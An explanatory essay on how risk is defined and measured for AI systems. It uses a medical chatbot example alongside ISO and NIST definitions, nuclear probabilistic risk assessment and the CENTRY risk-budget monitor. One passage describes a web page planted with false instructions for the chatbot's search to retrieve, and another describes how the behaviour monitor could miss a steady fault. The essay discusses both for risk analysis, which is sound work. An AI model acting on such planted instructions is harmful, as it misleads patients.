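# Defining risk for AI systems: likelihood, impact and the difficulty of saying what a risk is

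## What people mean by risk

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. People who build, test, buy or regulate AI systems assess risk to decide whether a system is fit for use, which safeguards it needs and how much testing is enough. Most begin with two quantities, how likely the damage is and how bad it would be. They disagree about what those quantities are, whether anyone can determine them for a system that learned its behaviour from data, and whether risk consists of them.

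Suppose a health service puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text, writes the answers. Patients have 10 million conversations with the chatbot a year. Before the launch, the service ran 100,000 test conversations, and the doctors who read them found no answer that would seriously injure a patient.

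People asked about the risk of this chatbot may give different answers, all of them reasonable, because they understand the question differently. The test team might report that it found no dangerous answers in 100,000 conversations. A statistician would point out that the chatbot has 10 million conversations a year. If one in a million ended in a serious injury, ten patients a year would be seriously injured, and a test of this size would most likely have missed the problem. A doctor might describe a particular accident, such as a man with chest pain who reads that he should lie down and rest. A security analyst would want to know who might tamper with the chatbot, and the finance director may be thinking of expected savings that fail to appear.

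In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates five technical senses of the word that are in wide use across disciplines. Each of them fits a sentence about the chatbot:

- An unwanted event that may or may not occur: "An overdose on the chatbot's advice is one of the risks of the new service."
- The cause of such an event: "The out-of-date dosage tables are the biggest risk we have."
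- The probability of such an event: "The risk of serious injury is one in a million per conversation."
- The statistical expectation value of such an event, which is its probability multiplied by its severity: "The risk is ten serious injuries a year."
- The fact that someone decides with known probabilities: "If we knew the injury rate, launching the chatbot would be a decision under risk; we don't, so it is a decision under uncertainty."

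A manager who replaces the dosage tables and announces that the risk is gone has removed one cause of injury, but if most injuries have other causes, the probability of an injury may have hardly changed. Arguments about AI risk often go wrong in the same way, because one side uses "risk" to mean a cause and the other uses it to mean a probability.

Many specialists use "risk" to mean only the expectation value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If the measure of severity is the number of people killed, the risk of an accident is the statistically expected number of deaths. For a system that can go wrong in several ways, the analyst adds up the products to get the expected harm. The calculation is centuries old, but calling the result "risk" dates from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents. Hansson notes that some risk analysts now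 regard this as the only correct usage. According to the linguistic evidence he cites, however, the technical definitions have had almost no effect on how people use the word outside technical work.

Some philosophers define risk without using probability. On the modal account that Hansson attributes to Duncan Pritchard, an event is risky if it happens in a close possible world, meaning that little would need to be different for it to happen. Suppose a patient was about to take a fatal dose but stopped because a neighbour happened to ring the doorbell. On this account she ran a high risk, regardless of the injury rate across 10 million conversations. But nobody has a clear way to define or determine the distance between possible worlds.

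### From hazard to harm

One accident can introduce most of the terms used to discuss risk. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and it replies that she can. Taking the two drugs together makes bleeding more likely, and after a week she is in hospital with a stomach bleed.

The bleed is the harm. Harm, broadly, is injury or loss to people, property, rights or the environment, though official definitions differ on what counts. Severity, which some standards call impact, is how bad the harm would be if it happened. A bleed that needs surgery is more severe than a rash.

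*Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, gives safety engineers a set of terms for what comes before the harm. It is a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A hazard is a "potential source of harm". Here the hazard is the chatbot's capacity to give wrong advice about medicines, which exists before anyone asks a question. A hazardous situation arises when people are exposed to the hazard, as the woman was when she typed her question. The hazardous event is the wrong reply. Even then harm need not follow, because a pharmacist might have refused to sell her the ibuprofen.

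ISO/IEC accordingly treat the probability of harm as depending on exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance to avoid or limit the harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one conversation in fifty concerns a combination of medicines, or 200,000 a year. In one out of 10,000 of those, the chatbot approves a dangerous combination, which happens 20 times a year. Half of these patients act on the answer before anybody stops them, so ten patients a year come to harm, or one per million conversations. A more careful check at the pharmacy counter would lower that figure without any change to the chatbot.

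A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail. Approving a dangerous combination of medicines is one failure mode of the chatbot, and failing to send a patient with chest pain to the emergency department is another. A scenario is a description of the events that lead from a cause to a harm, like the story of the woman with the sore back. The same failure mode can appear in many scenarios, including some where a pharmacist catches the error and others where the patient dies.

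Engineers also distinguish random from systematic failures. A random failure happens at a time nobody could have predicted, as when a pump stops because a seal has worn out. Software has no parts that wear out, but it can fail systematically. If the chatbot's reference material contains a wrong dose, for example, the error can recur whenever a patient asks a question that draws on that entry.

Security analysts start from threats and vulnerabilities. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could do damage by way of an information system, and a vulnerability as a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit. Suppose the chatbot searches the web for recent advice, and a campaigner against vaccination writes a page of false instructions for it to find. The campaigner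 is the source of the threat, and the vulnerability is that no part of the system checks where a page came from. Most security work concerns enemies, as the word "threat" suggests, but NIST also counts human error (such as a technician deleting the drug database by mistake), equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats.

The risk also depends on whether one means the model, the system or the deployment. The model is the trained network. The system is the product around it, including its search function, filters and screen. The deployment is the use of that product by particular people for a particular purpose. Another company could use the same model to sell train tickets, and its customers would rarely ask about warfarin. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, warns that the developer of a trained model and the organisation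 that deploys it may see its risks differently, and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use. The 100,000 test conversations measure a system before its deployment.

### Chance, belief and ignorance

Likelihood is the general word for how probable or frequent an event is, whether expressed in numbers or in words like "rare". A probability is a number between 0 and 1, and it can stand for two different things.

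Probability can mean a frequency or a degree of belief, which philosophers often call objective and subjective probability. As a frequency, a one-in-a-million probability of injury means that, over a long run of conversations with a chatbot, about one in every million leads to injury. A degree of belief is different. A doctor on the health service's safety board might put the chance that the next version of the chatbot will be more dangerous than the present one at 5%. The doctor can't get this figure by counting cases, because there will be only one next version. The 5% measures the doctor's confidence, and another doctor with the same information might say 20%.

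In practice, there is no sharp line between risk and uncertainty. A manufacturer with decades of records on a valve can treat its failure frequency as known, but for a new type of valve it has to ask experts for an estimate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice and coins known to be fair. Strictly, then, almost every real decision is a decision under uncertainty, and treating it as a decision under risk is a deliberate simplification. This is often useful, but the worse the records are, the more it distorts.

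A related distinction is between chance in the world and lack of knowledge about it. Chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, so by chance the same question may get a sound answer on Monday and a dangerous one on Tuesday. The dangerous answer comes up at some rate, but the health service does not know what that rate is. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Further testing can reduce it, but does not change how much the answers vary.

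The economist Frank Knight (1921) illustrated the puzzle in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* with two men about to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, so he has to treat the colours as equally likely. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The probability of red for the first man could be one half, or it could be three quarters without his knowing it. Knight saw that the second answer, taken further, leaves no use for probabilities, because someone who knew everything about the urn and the hand would know which ball was coming. But he thought ignorance was an inadequate explanation of all probability, given how well calculations of chance work in practice. In these terms, the health service has drawn 100,000 balls from an urn whose contents it has never seen, and all of them were red.

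Knight is best known for reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He described two ways to measure it. Anyone can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the odds of a fire that way, but an insurer can count how many buildings of a given type burn down in a year. Knight also gave the example of champagne production, where a nearly constant share of the bottles bursts. The producer treats the loss as a fixed cost, alongside labour and materials, so it creates no uncertainty that matters to the business. Neither method works when a situation is so nearly unique that no group of similar cases exists, and people then have to rely on judgement alone.

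Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. Insurers adjust the figure for a whole class of buildings when they know something about a particular building, and that adjustment is partly judgement. Errors of judgement also tend to partly cancel out over many decisions. Knight also wrote that someone facing a single decision will act on an opinion that the odds are three in four just as he would on a measured frequency.

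The chatbot is hard to place on either side of this line. It has ten million conversations a year, but they are much less alike than the champagne bottles in one cellar. A question about hay fever has little in common with a message from a suicidal teenager. An actuary would sort the conversations into finer classes, which would leave fewer cases in each. The tests are evidence about next year only to the extent that next year's conversations and chatbot are of the same kind as those tested. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to missing knowledge. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and an automatic fitting process produces a model's inner workings, so even its developers have no complete plan of them.

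### Four official definitions

People writing a risk assessment usually look for an official definition. Product safety engineers use the one in Guide 51. ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on managing the risks that organisations face in any industry, has another, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry reproduces it from the 2018 edition. NIST supplies two more, one in the security guide (Special Publication 800-30, current revision September 2012) and one in the AI Risk Management Framework.

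| Document | What risk is | Who or what is affected | Do good effects count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | People's health, property, the environment | No |
| ISO 31000, from the European Union Agency for Railways | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | Objectives of any kind | Yes |
| NIST, SP 800-30 | A "measure of the extent to which an entity is threatened" by a possible event; "typically a function of" adverse impacts and likelihood | Organisations and their assets, individuals, the nation | No |
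| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | A "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of the "magnitude or degree" of its consequences | Individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment, the planet | Yes |

The Guide 51 wording predates the current guide. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's terminology database, takes it from the 1999 edition. The European Union's AI Act, which sets different legal duties for AI systems depending largely on their purpose, now defines risk in the same words, apart from an added "the" and "an" (point 2 of the European Commission's *Article 3* text). The EU changed other definitions in that article when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it did not change this one.

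Definitions of risk that use the same words can cover different things, depending on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51 limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The article in the AI Act does not define harm, but a recital in the text from the Council of the European Union mentions harm that is "material or immaterial", including psychological, societal and economic harm. If the chatbot reveals a patient's HIV status to her employer and her health does not suffer, the disclosure fits the AI Act's account of harm but has no obvious place in Guide 51's.

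ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes neither harm nor probability. The first note to the definition explains that an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. If a health service's chatbot frees more of nurses' time than planned, that deviation falls under risk just as an injury does. Likelihood appears only in a later note, as one of the terms in which people usually express risk. A related standard on asset management, whose text the European Union Agency for Railways also reproduces, describes uncertainty as a state of deficient information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. Knight treated risk and uncertainty as separate concepts, whereas ISO 31000 makes uncertainty part of the definition of risk.

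The definition also does not specify whose objectives count. In a guideline for organisations, they will normally be the organisation's own, so a health service would count an injury to a patient as a risk because patient safety is one of its aims. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI because the risks they have in mind reach well beyond the developer. The ISO 31000 wording may change. According to ISO's *Risk management* page, a third edition, which will replace the 2018 text, is at the committee-draft stage.

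SP 800-30 comes from information security, where risks arise from the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of the systems that hold it. The poisoned web page fits that description well, but the answer about ibuprofen fits it awkwardly, because nobody stole, altered or blocked anything and the chatbot was running as its builders had set it up. SP 800-30 covers likelihood in more detail than the bare definitions do. NIST first estimates how likely a threat event is to begin or occur, then how likely it is to do damage once it has, and ties the estimate to a stated period such as the next six months or the next year. A likelihood of "one in a million" is incomplete without a unit such as "per conversation" or "per year".

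The AI Risk Management Framework draws on both traditions. NIST adapted ISO 31000's idea that consequences can be good or bad, and added that, for the bad ones, risk is a function of the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. Its list of who can be harmed is the longest of the four, and the harms include threats to civil liberties and rights. NIST also cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low. This framework, too, is under revision.

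"Combination", "function" and "composite measure" are loose terms, and none of the definitions that use them requires multiplying likelihood by impact. SP 800-30 states that its risk model contains no algorithm for combining the values. All four definitions also leave open whether the likelihood is a frequency or someone's degree of belief. The health service could therefore describe its chatbot's risk as "ten expected serious injuries a year" or as "very unlikely, severe", and both would fit the definition in Guide 51.

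## Risk as probability and severity of harm

Suppose a health service has £100,000 to spend on safety. It can buy a filter that would halve the number of patients its chatbot injures, or it can fit handrails in its hospitals to prevent falls. The two dangers have little in common, so the service needs a measure that applies to both. It can't compare them by severity alone, because either can kill, or by likelihood alone, because many falls cause nothing worse than a bruise. The best argument for defining risk by probability and severity together is that people who run hospitals, power plants or AI systems constantly have to make such choices, and a measure that leaves out either quantity will often favour the wrong option.

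Switching the chatbot off would also carry risk, because patients would search the web or wait days for an appointment, and some would come to harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, started from the premise that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. They thought it pointless to ask in isolation whether a risk is acceptable. A rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and even a small risk is unacceptable if another option offers the same benefits more safely.

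The simplest common measure is expected harm:

Expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario, s is its severity, and the sum runs over all n scenarios. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, has the same formula for damage in euros per year. For the chatbot, with one serious injury per million conversations, the formula again gives ten injuries a year (10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1).

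The filter would prevent five of these injuries, at a cost of £20,000 each. If the handrails would prevent eight serious falls for the same total cost, or £12,500 each, they are better value. But this comparison treats a stomach bleed and a broken wrist as equally bad. If the service decides that a bleed is twice as bad, preventing five bleeds is equivalent to preventing ten broken wrists, and the filter is better value. The formula cannot determine how to compare injuries, but anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute.

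### Accidents that have never happened

Ten serious injuries a year would probably show up in hospital records eventually, but some dangers leave no such record. When American officials wanted to know the risk from nuclear power plants in the early 1970s, no commercial reactor of the types then in use had ever melted its fuel. A 1957 government study had estimated the damage from a worst-case accident but not its likelihood, which there was no way to calculate. During an attempt to update the study in 1965, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. Bartel (2016) points out in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the nuclear regulator, that at the lower probability a reactor might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

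The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first full-scale attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. The study defined risk as the frequency of an accident multiplied by the magnitude of its consequences. Records showed, for example, that Americans had about 15 million car accidents a year, with one death for every 300 accidents, which gives a risk of 50,000 deaths a year. The team had no reactor accidents to count, so it had to work out their frequency in another way.

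Engineers estimated the chance of a rare event by breaking it down into more common ones. Probably nobody has ever seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone can find the chance by multiplying fifty halves together. Similarly, engineers had no records of melted reactor cores, but they had records of failed pumps, valves and pipes. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the historian Thomas Wellock calls the task mind-boggling, because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components.

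The team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward in time, according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

In an invented example, one of a reactor's main cooling pipes breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The outcome then depends on whether the plant has electric power and whether the emergency cooling system works. That would give four combinations, but the emergency pumps need electricity, so working cooling without power is impossible.

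| Electric power | Emergency cooling | Outcome | Frequency per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Core stays cool | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Works | Fails (1 in 1,000) | Core melts | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 million |
| Fails (1 in 10,000) | Cannot work | Core melts | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million |

Adding the last two rows gives 1.1 core melts per million years. The 1 in 1,000 chance that the emergency cooling fails comes from a fault tree. Suppose the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the valve they share sticks. Each pump fails on 1 occasion in 50, so both fail on 1 in 2,500, or 0.0004. The valve sticks with a probability of 0.0006. Probabilities joined by "and" multiply, and small ones joined by "or" add, so the total is 0.0004 + 0.0006 = 0.001.

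Multiplying the two pump figures is correct only if the pumps fail independently. A technician who services one pump wrongly may well do the same to the other, and then both fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten were of this kind, both pumps would fail on at least 1 occasion in 500, five times as often as the tree implies. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until 1975, blamed common-cause failures for much of the error in the 1965 estimates, which were far too low. Rasmussen's team worked hard to find them.

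The real trees covered thousands of accident paths. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, using 140,000 combinations to calculate the effects on people. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They calculated that most core melts would kill few or no people soon afterwards. The chance of an accident with ten or more such deaths was 1 in 3 million per reactor per year, and the chance of one with 1,000 or more was 1 in 100 million. According to Bartel, the estimated frequency was higher than people had expected and the consequences of most accidents were smaller.

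Rasmussen's team saw no general agreement on the value of a life, and reported early deaths, early illnesses, later health effects and property damage separately. Some analysts of workplace accidents, by contrast, added deaths and injuries together by counting a death as 6,000 lost working days. Rasmussen's team also warned that an average can be wrong for everybody. About 1 American in 10,000 died from a fall in 1967, but the rate was 7.5 in 10,000 for people aged 65 and over and 0.3 in 10,000 for younger people. The chatbot's ten injuries a year would be spread just as unevenly, with far more among patients who take blood thinners than among those who ask about hay fever.

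### The Lewis review

The study came with a short executive summary, which many more people read than the main report. It compared reactors with plane crashes, dam failures and meteorites, and reactors looked very safe by comparison. Before the final version appeared, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as being dealt four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are known almost exactly, unlike the reactor figures. After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, the regulator appointed seven experts to review it, including past critics and defenders of the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group.

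Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed Rasmussen's study in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They found event trees and fault trees sound and urged the regulator to use them more widely. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience had already established. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made many cautious assumptions and given no credit for what quick-thinking operators might do to save a plant, which pushed the figures up, but it had also missed scenarios and handled common causes of failure poorly, which pushed them down. The group was sure, however, that the margins of error were "greatly understated", because the data were thin and the statistics faulty. It also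 found Rasmussen's report so obscure that outsiders could hardly check the calculations.

Lewis clarified in a broadcast interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group thought Rasmussen had understated the uncertainty but had no reason to think he had understated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defended the study's conclusions but agreed that it had understated the uncertainty. It concluded that the study's average figure was most likely twelve times too high, and its error bars thirteen times too narrow.

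The regulator accepted the findings. In a policy statement of January 1979, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. Newspapers reported this, but the statement also supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A pump failure led to a small loss of coolant, made worse by a valve that stuck open and by operators who misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the regulator was giving them too little attention. Using the trees, the team had identified the right kind of accident, even though nobody could be sure of the probabilities. In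 1995 the regulator formally endorsed the method, now called probabilistic risk assessment.

### A set of triplets

Two years after the Three Mile Island accident, Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the complete set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Bartel reports that the American nuclear regulator still uses the three questions.

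Kaplan and Garrick turn the list of triplets into a curve. Suppose the health service expects the coming year to go in one of four ways, each with its own probability and number of serious injuries. The scenarios must not overlap, so the staff classify the year by the worst thing that happens in it.

| Scenario | Probability | Serious injuries | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
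| Only scattered errors | 0.60 | 5 | 1.00 |
| A wrong dose stays in the reference material for a month | 0.30 | 10 | 0.40 |
| A new version gives worse advice about chest pain | 0.09 | 30 | 0.10 |
| An update approves dangerous drug combinations, and nobody notices for weeks | 0.01 | 130 | 0.01 |

The first step is to list the scenarios from mildest to most severe. The second is to fill in the last column by adding up the probabilities from the bottom. The probability of at least 130 injuries in a year is 0.01. For at least 30 it is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, for at least 10 it is 0.40, and every year has at least 5. The last step is to draw a graph with the number of injuries along the bottom and the probability of at least that many up the side. The graph is a staircase that goes down to the right. Each scenario stands for a group of similar ones of slightly different severity, so Kaplan and Garrick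 draw a smooth line through the steps and call it the risk curve.

The expected harm of this chatbot is 0.60 × 5 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 130 = 10 serious injuries, which is also the area under the staircase. Many different staircases have the same area. Suppose a second company offers a simpler chatbot that can only quote from approved leaflets. It often gives patients an answer that doesn't quite fit their question, and it causes 8 serious injuries in half of all years and 12 in the other half. Its expected harm is also 10.

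| Serious injuries in a year | First chatbot | Leaflet chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 40% | 100% |
| 12 or more | 10% | 50% |
| 30 or more | 10% | 0% |
| 130 or more | 1% | 0% |

In most years the first chatbot causes less harm than the leaflet chatbot, but it is the only one that can cause disastrous harm in a single year. The curves cross, so neither system is safer at every level of harm. A hospital manager who must keep enough beds free might prefer the leaflet chatbot, while a patient who cares only about her own chance of injury might have no preference.

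Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability "times" consequence and preferred probability "and" consequence. Multiplying can give a rare disaster and a frequent mishap the same risk, which they thought was clearly wrong. Rasmussen's team had already noticed that the public minds an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years far more than one that kills one person every year, although both average one death a year. Someone who thinks every death counts equally can reply that the public is wrong and that expected harm is the right guide. A curve of probability against severity allows for that view, because expected harm can be calculated from it, but the curve can't be recovered from expected harm.

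Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk curve is still not enough, because somebody always asks how confident the analyst is in it. To answer that question, they distinguish frequency from degree of belief, and use "probability" only for degree of belief. For example, someone with a coin that may be bent can put the chance of heads on the next toss at one half. But to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, she has to spread her belief over a wide range of frequencies.

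The chatbot service would likewise get one definite curve if it could run the coming year thousands of times and record how often each scenario happened. It can't, so its staff have to spread their belief over many possible curves. They might be 50% confident that at most 1 in 14 of those years would have 30 or more injuries, and 90% confident that at most 1 in 5 would. Joining up the 50% figures for every number of injuries gives one curve, and joining up the 90% figures gives another. The full statement of the risk is the set of these curves, one for each confidence level, and the single curve from the table is their average.

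A family of curves makes the margin of error part of the risk, which addresses the Lewis group's main complaint. The analyst still has to get the margins right. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two rational people with exactly the same evidence would have to draw the same family, but real experts seldom have the same evidence or weigh it the same way. The risk researcher Terje Aven has also objected that even a probability assigned to a frequency can hide how little the analyst knows.

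### Scenarios nobody thought of

Everything so far depends on the list of scenarios, which may be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who worries only about the accidents the analysts haven't thought of, and who will never be satisfied however careful the analysts are.

They gave two answers. The first is that the objection applies to every option. A country that gives up nuclear reactors will burn coal or do without electricity, and any list of what might go wrong then is also incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot count against one option. But some lists are much less complete than others. The health service knows far more about how a telephone line staffed by nurses can go wrong than about how a chatbot can, and the chatbot's less complete list may well be a reason to prefer the nurses.

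The other answer is to add a line called "other" to the table, covering all the scenarios nobody has listed, and to give it a probability like the rest. Kaplan and Garrick noted that the analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about it, which is that no such scenario has happened yet. If one had, it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this evidence should change the probability.

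Suppose the staff think the chance of an unlisted failure in any year is either 1% or 50%, and consider the two equally likely. A year without such a failure has a probability of 0.99 if the chance is 1%, and 0.5 if it is 50%. After one such year, the probability that the chance is 50% therefore falls from a half to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99), or about a third. After ten, it is about one in a thousand. A long record without unlisted failures can thus rule out their being frequent, even when nobody knows what they would be.

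The reply has several weaknesses for a chatbot. First, a clean record, like a clean test, is evidence only about roughly the same system, and the health service may change the language model several times in a year.

Another weakness is that the "other" line would show no events even if three unforeseen failures hit the chatbot in two years, because the staff would add each failure to the list. The staff could better estimate how many surprises are still to come by looking at how fast the list has been growing.

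A quiet record also gives hardly any information about severity. The staff might conclude that an unlisted failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year, but they also need a consequence for the triplet, and the failure could injure three people or three thousand. The expected harm of the "other" line would then be anything from 0.03 to 30 injuries a year, compared with 10 for everything on the list. A rough figure for unlisted failures makes little difference when analysts know most of the ways a system can fail, but otherwise it can decide the result, and it will mostly reflect the opinion they started with.

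The ways a reactor can cause a serious accident are easier to list than the ways a chatbot can cause harm. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove their list was complete, but they knew where all the significant radioactivity in a plant was, and that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted. Any scenario they had missed would still have to melt the fuel, and physics limits how that can happen. Chatbot harms don't all depend on a single event like this. A chatbot can give a wrong dose, miss a symptom or reply carelessly to someone thinking of suicide, and its developers have no complete account of how it produces its answers.

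Lewis and colleagues thought it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They wrote that analysts should instead be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. The Reactor Safety Study seems to have met this standard better than the reviewers expected. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers, said forty years later that the study had not missed any important accident sequence. The review group had been less sure at the time, especially about fires, earthquakes and human mistakes.

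In a keynote speech to risk analysts, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) said that the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis is that it is incomplete. He mostly meant that analysts leave out known dangers, rather than unknown ones. Studies of nuclear plants often omit the effects on people and land outside the site, how operators might recover from an accident, or what happens when several reactors or the surrounding roads and power lines fail together. Some omit uncertainty altogether. Garrick said analysts know how to do better, but regulations don't require it and too many decision-makers are content to comply. Adding an "other" category for missing dangers wouldn't solve this, and could make it worse by giving analysts somewhere to put dangers they could have studied.

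### A risk budget for AI

In the same speech, Garrick mentioned machine superintelligence among the hazards that risk analysts should be thinking about. A recent proposal for everyday AI systems shows what the approach might look like in practice. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of the harm that results from a system's behaviour:

R = ∫ L(ω) p(ω) dω

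Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability density and L(ω) is the amount of harm it does. The integral replaces the earlier sum when outcomes vary continuously. L(ω) has to account for how severe the harm is, how many people and systems it could affect and how quickly it could spread. The probabilities depend on the deployment, so R does too.

Banerjee and Raju then divide the total into three parts, for data, hardware and models:

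R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

They call this a working approximation. The three parts interact, and it may be impossible to tell from a system's behaviour alone which one caused a problem. The basic version has no separate terms for human oversight or the setting in which people use the system, although a user could add them.

Each part has a budget, which is the most risk it may contribute. Suppose the health service will tolerate 10 serious injuries a year and allots 4 to the data, 1 to the hardware and 5 to the model. The latest estimates are 6, 0.5 and 3. The total of 9.5 is within the overall budget, but the data exceed their budget, perhaps because of the out-of-date dosage tables. Banerjee and Raju consider a system to be in its proper operating range only if every part is within its budget, so the service would have to act.

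Nobody can observe these risks directly, so CENTRY estimates them with a second program that monitors the AI system. The monitor has no access to the system's internals. It records the system's inputs and actions, predicts the next exchange, and measures how far the real one differs from the prediction, a quantity called surprise. It then updates its estimates of four hidden variables. One changes quickly and tracks the course of the interaction, and the other three change slowly and represent the risk from data, hardware and the model. To help the monitor link behaviour to causes, developers can train it on records from experiments, audits and investigations of past incidents. When a risk rating gets too high, the monitor can restrict a dataset, cut computing power or change the model's settings. The aim is to keep the probability that any part exceeds its budget within a set period below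 a small agreed figure.

The support for CENTRY is mainly mathematical. None of the seven contributions that Banerjee and Raju list measures how well the method works on an AI system in use. They offer an illustrative example and theorems about how reliably a system stays within its budget, how long the monitor takes to detect a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. The theorems depend on assumptions, and an important one for the budgets is that the ratings are calibrated to real harm. Before the health service could read a rating as "six injuries a year", someone would need to have compared many ratings with many actual injuries, and a new system has no such history. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of danger. A chatbot that has approved the same harmful drug combination since its first day is behaving as predicted, so the monitor would have to detect the fault from its training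 records.

Even with perfect ratings, a budget for expected harm would treat the two chatbots from the earlier table alike. Both would use up an allowance of ten injuries a year, although only one has a 1% chance of injuring 130 people. The service could avoid this by making L rise faster than the number of people injured, but it would then have to decide how much more one accident with 130 victims should count than 130 accidents with one victim each.

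## Risk as uncertainty about consequences

Expected harm, risk curves and risk budgets all need probabilities, but Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, argues that risk itself can be defined without them. People who drive to work face risk even if nobody has estimated their chance of a crash. In *On how to define, understand and describe risk* (2010), Aven proposed replacing "probability" in the definition with "uncertainty", because analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook what they don't know.

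Another of his papers, *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (2010), gives an example from the oil industry. An analyst in the 1970s has to estimate the chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems from the work over the next 30 years. There are no strong signs of danger, so the analyst puts it at 1%. Many divers later had severe health problems. A reader who saw only the 1% could not have known whether it was based on thousands of medical histories or, as in this case, on a poor understanding of the effects of diving.

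### Events, consequences and uncertainty

Aven writes risk as

Risk = (A, C, U)

A is an event, C is its consequences, and U is the uncertainty about both. The brackets group the three together and don't represent a calculation. For the chatbot, A might be a reply that approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. C could be anything from no effect to a fatal bleed. U is the uncertainty about whether the chatbot will give this reply and what will happen to the patient if it does.

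A definition of risk must include both consequences (C) and uncertainty (U). The number of people killed on a country's roads changes little from year to year, so if risk were only uncertainty, driving would count as a small risk even in a country where thousands die on the roads each year.

To assess a risk, analysts need a fuller description:

Risk description = (A, C, U, P, K)

P is a knowledge-based probability, or degree of belief. An assessor who gives an event a probability of one in a million is as uncertain about it as about drawing the only red ball at random from an urn of a million balls. K is the background knowledge on which P is based, including data, models and assumptions. U stays in the description because P may not capture all the uncertainty.

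Aven regards a degree of belief as part of the description of risk because it depends on who assigns it, whereas nobody would dispute that the future is unknown. By this reasoning, Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, like expected harm, are a way to describe or model risk.

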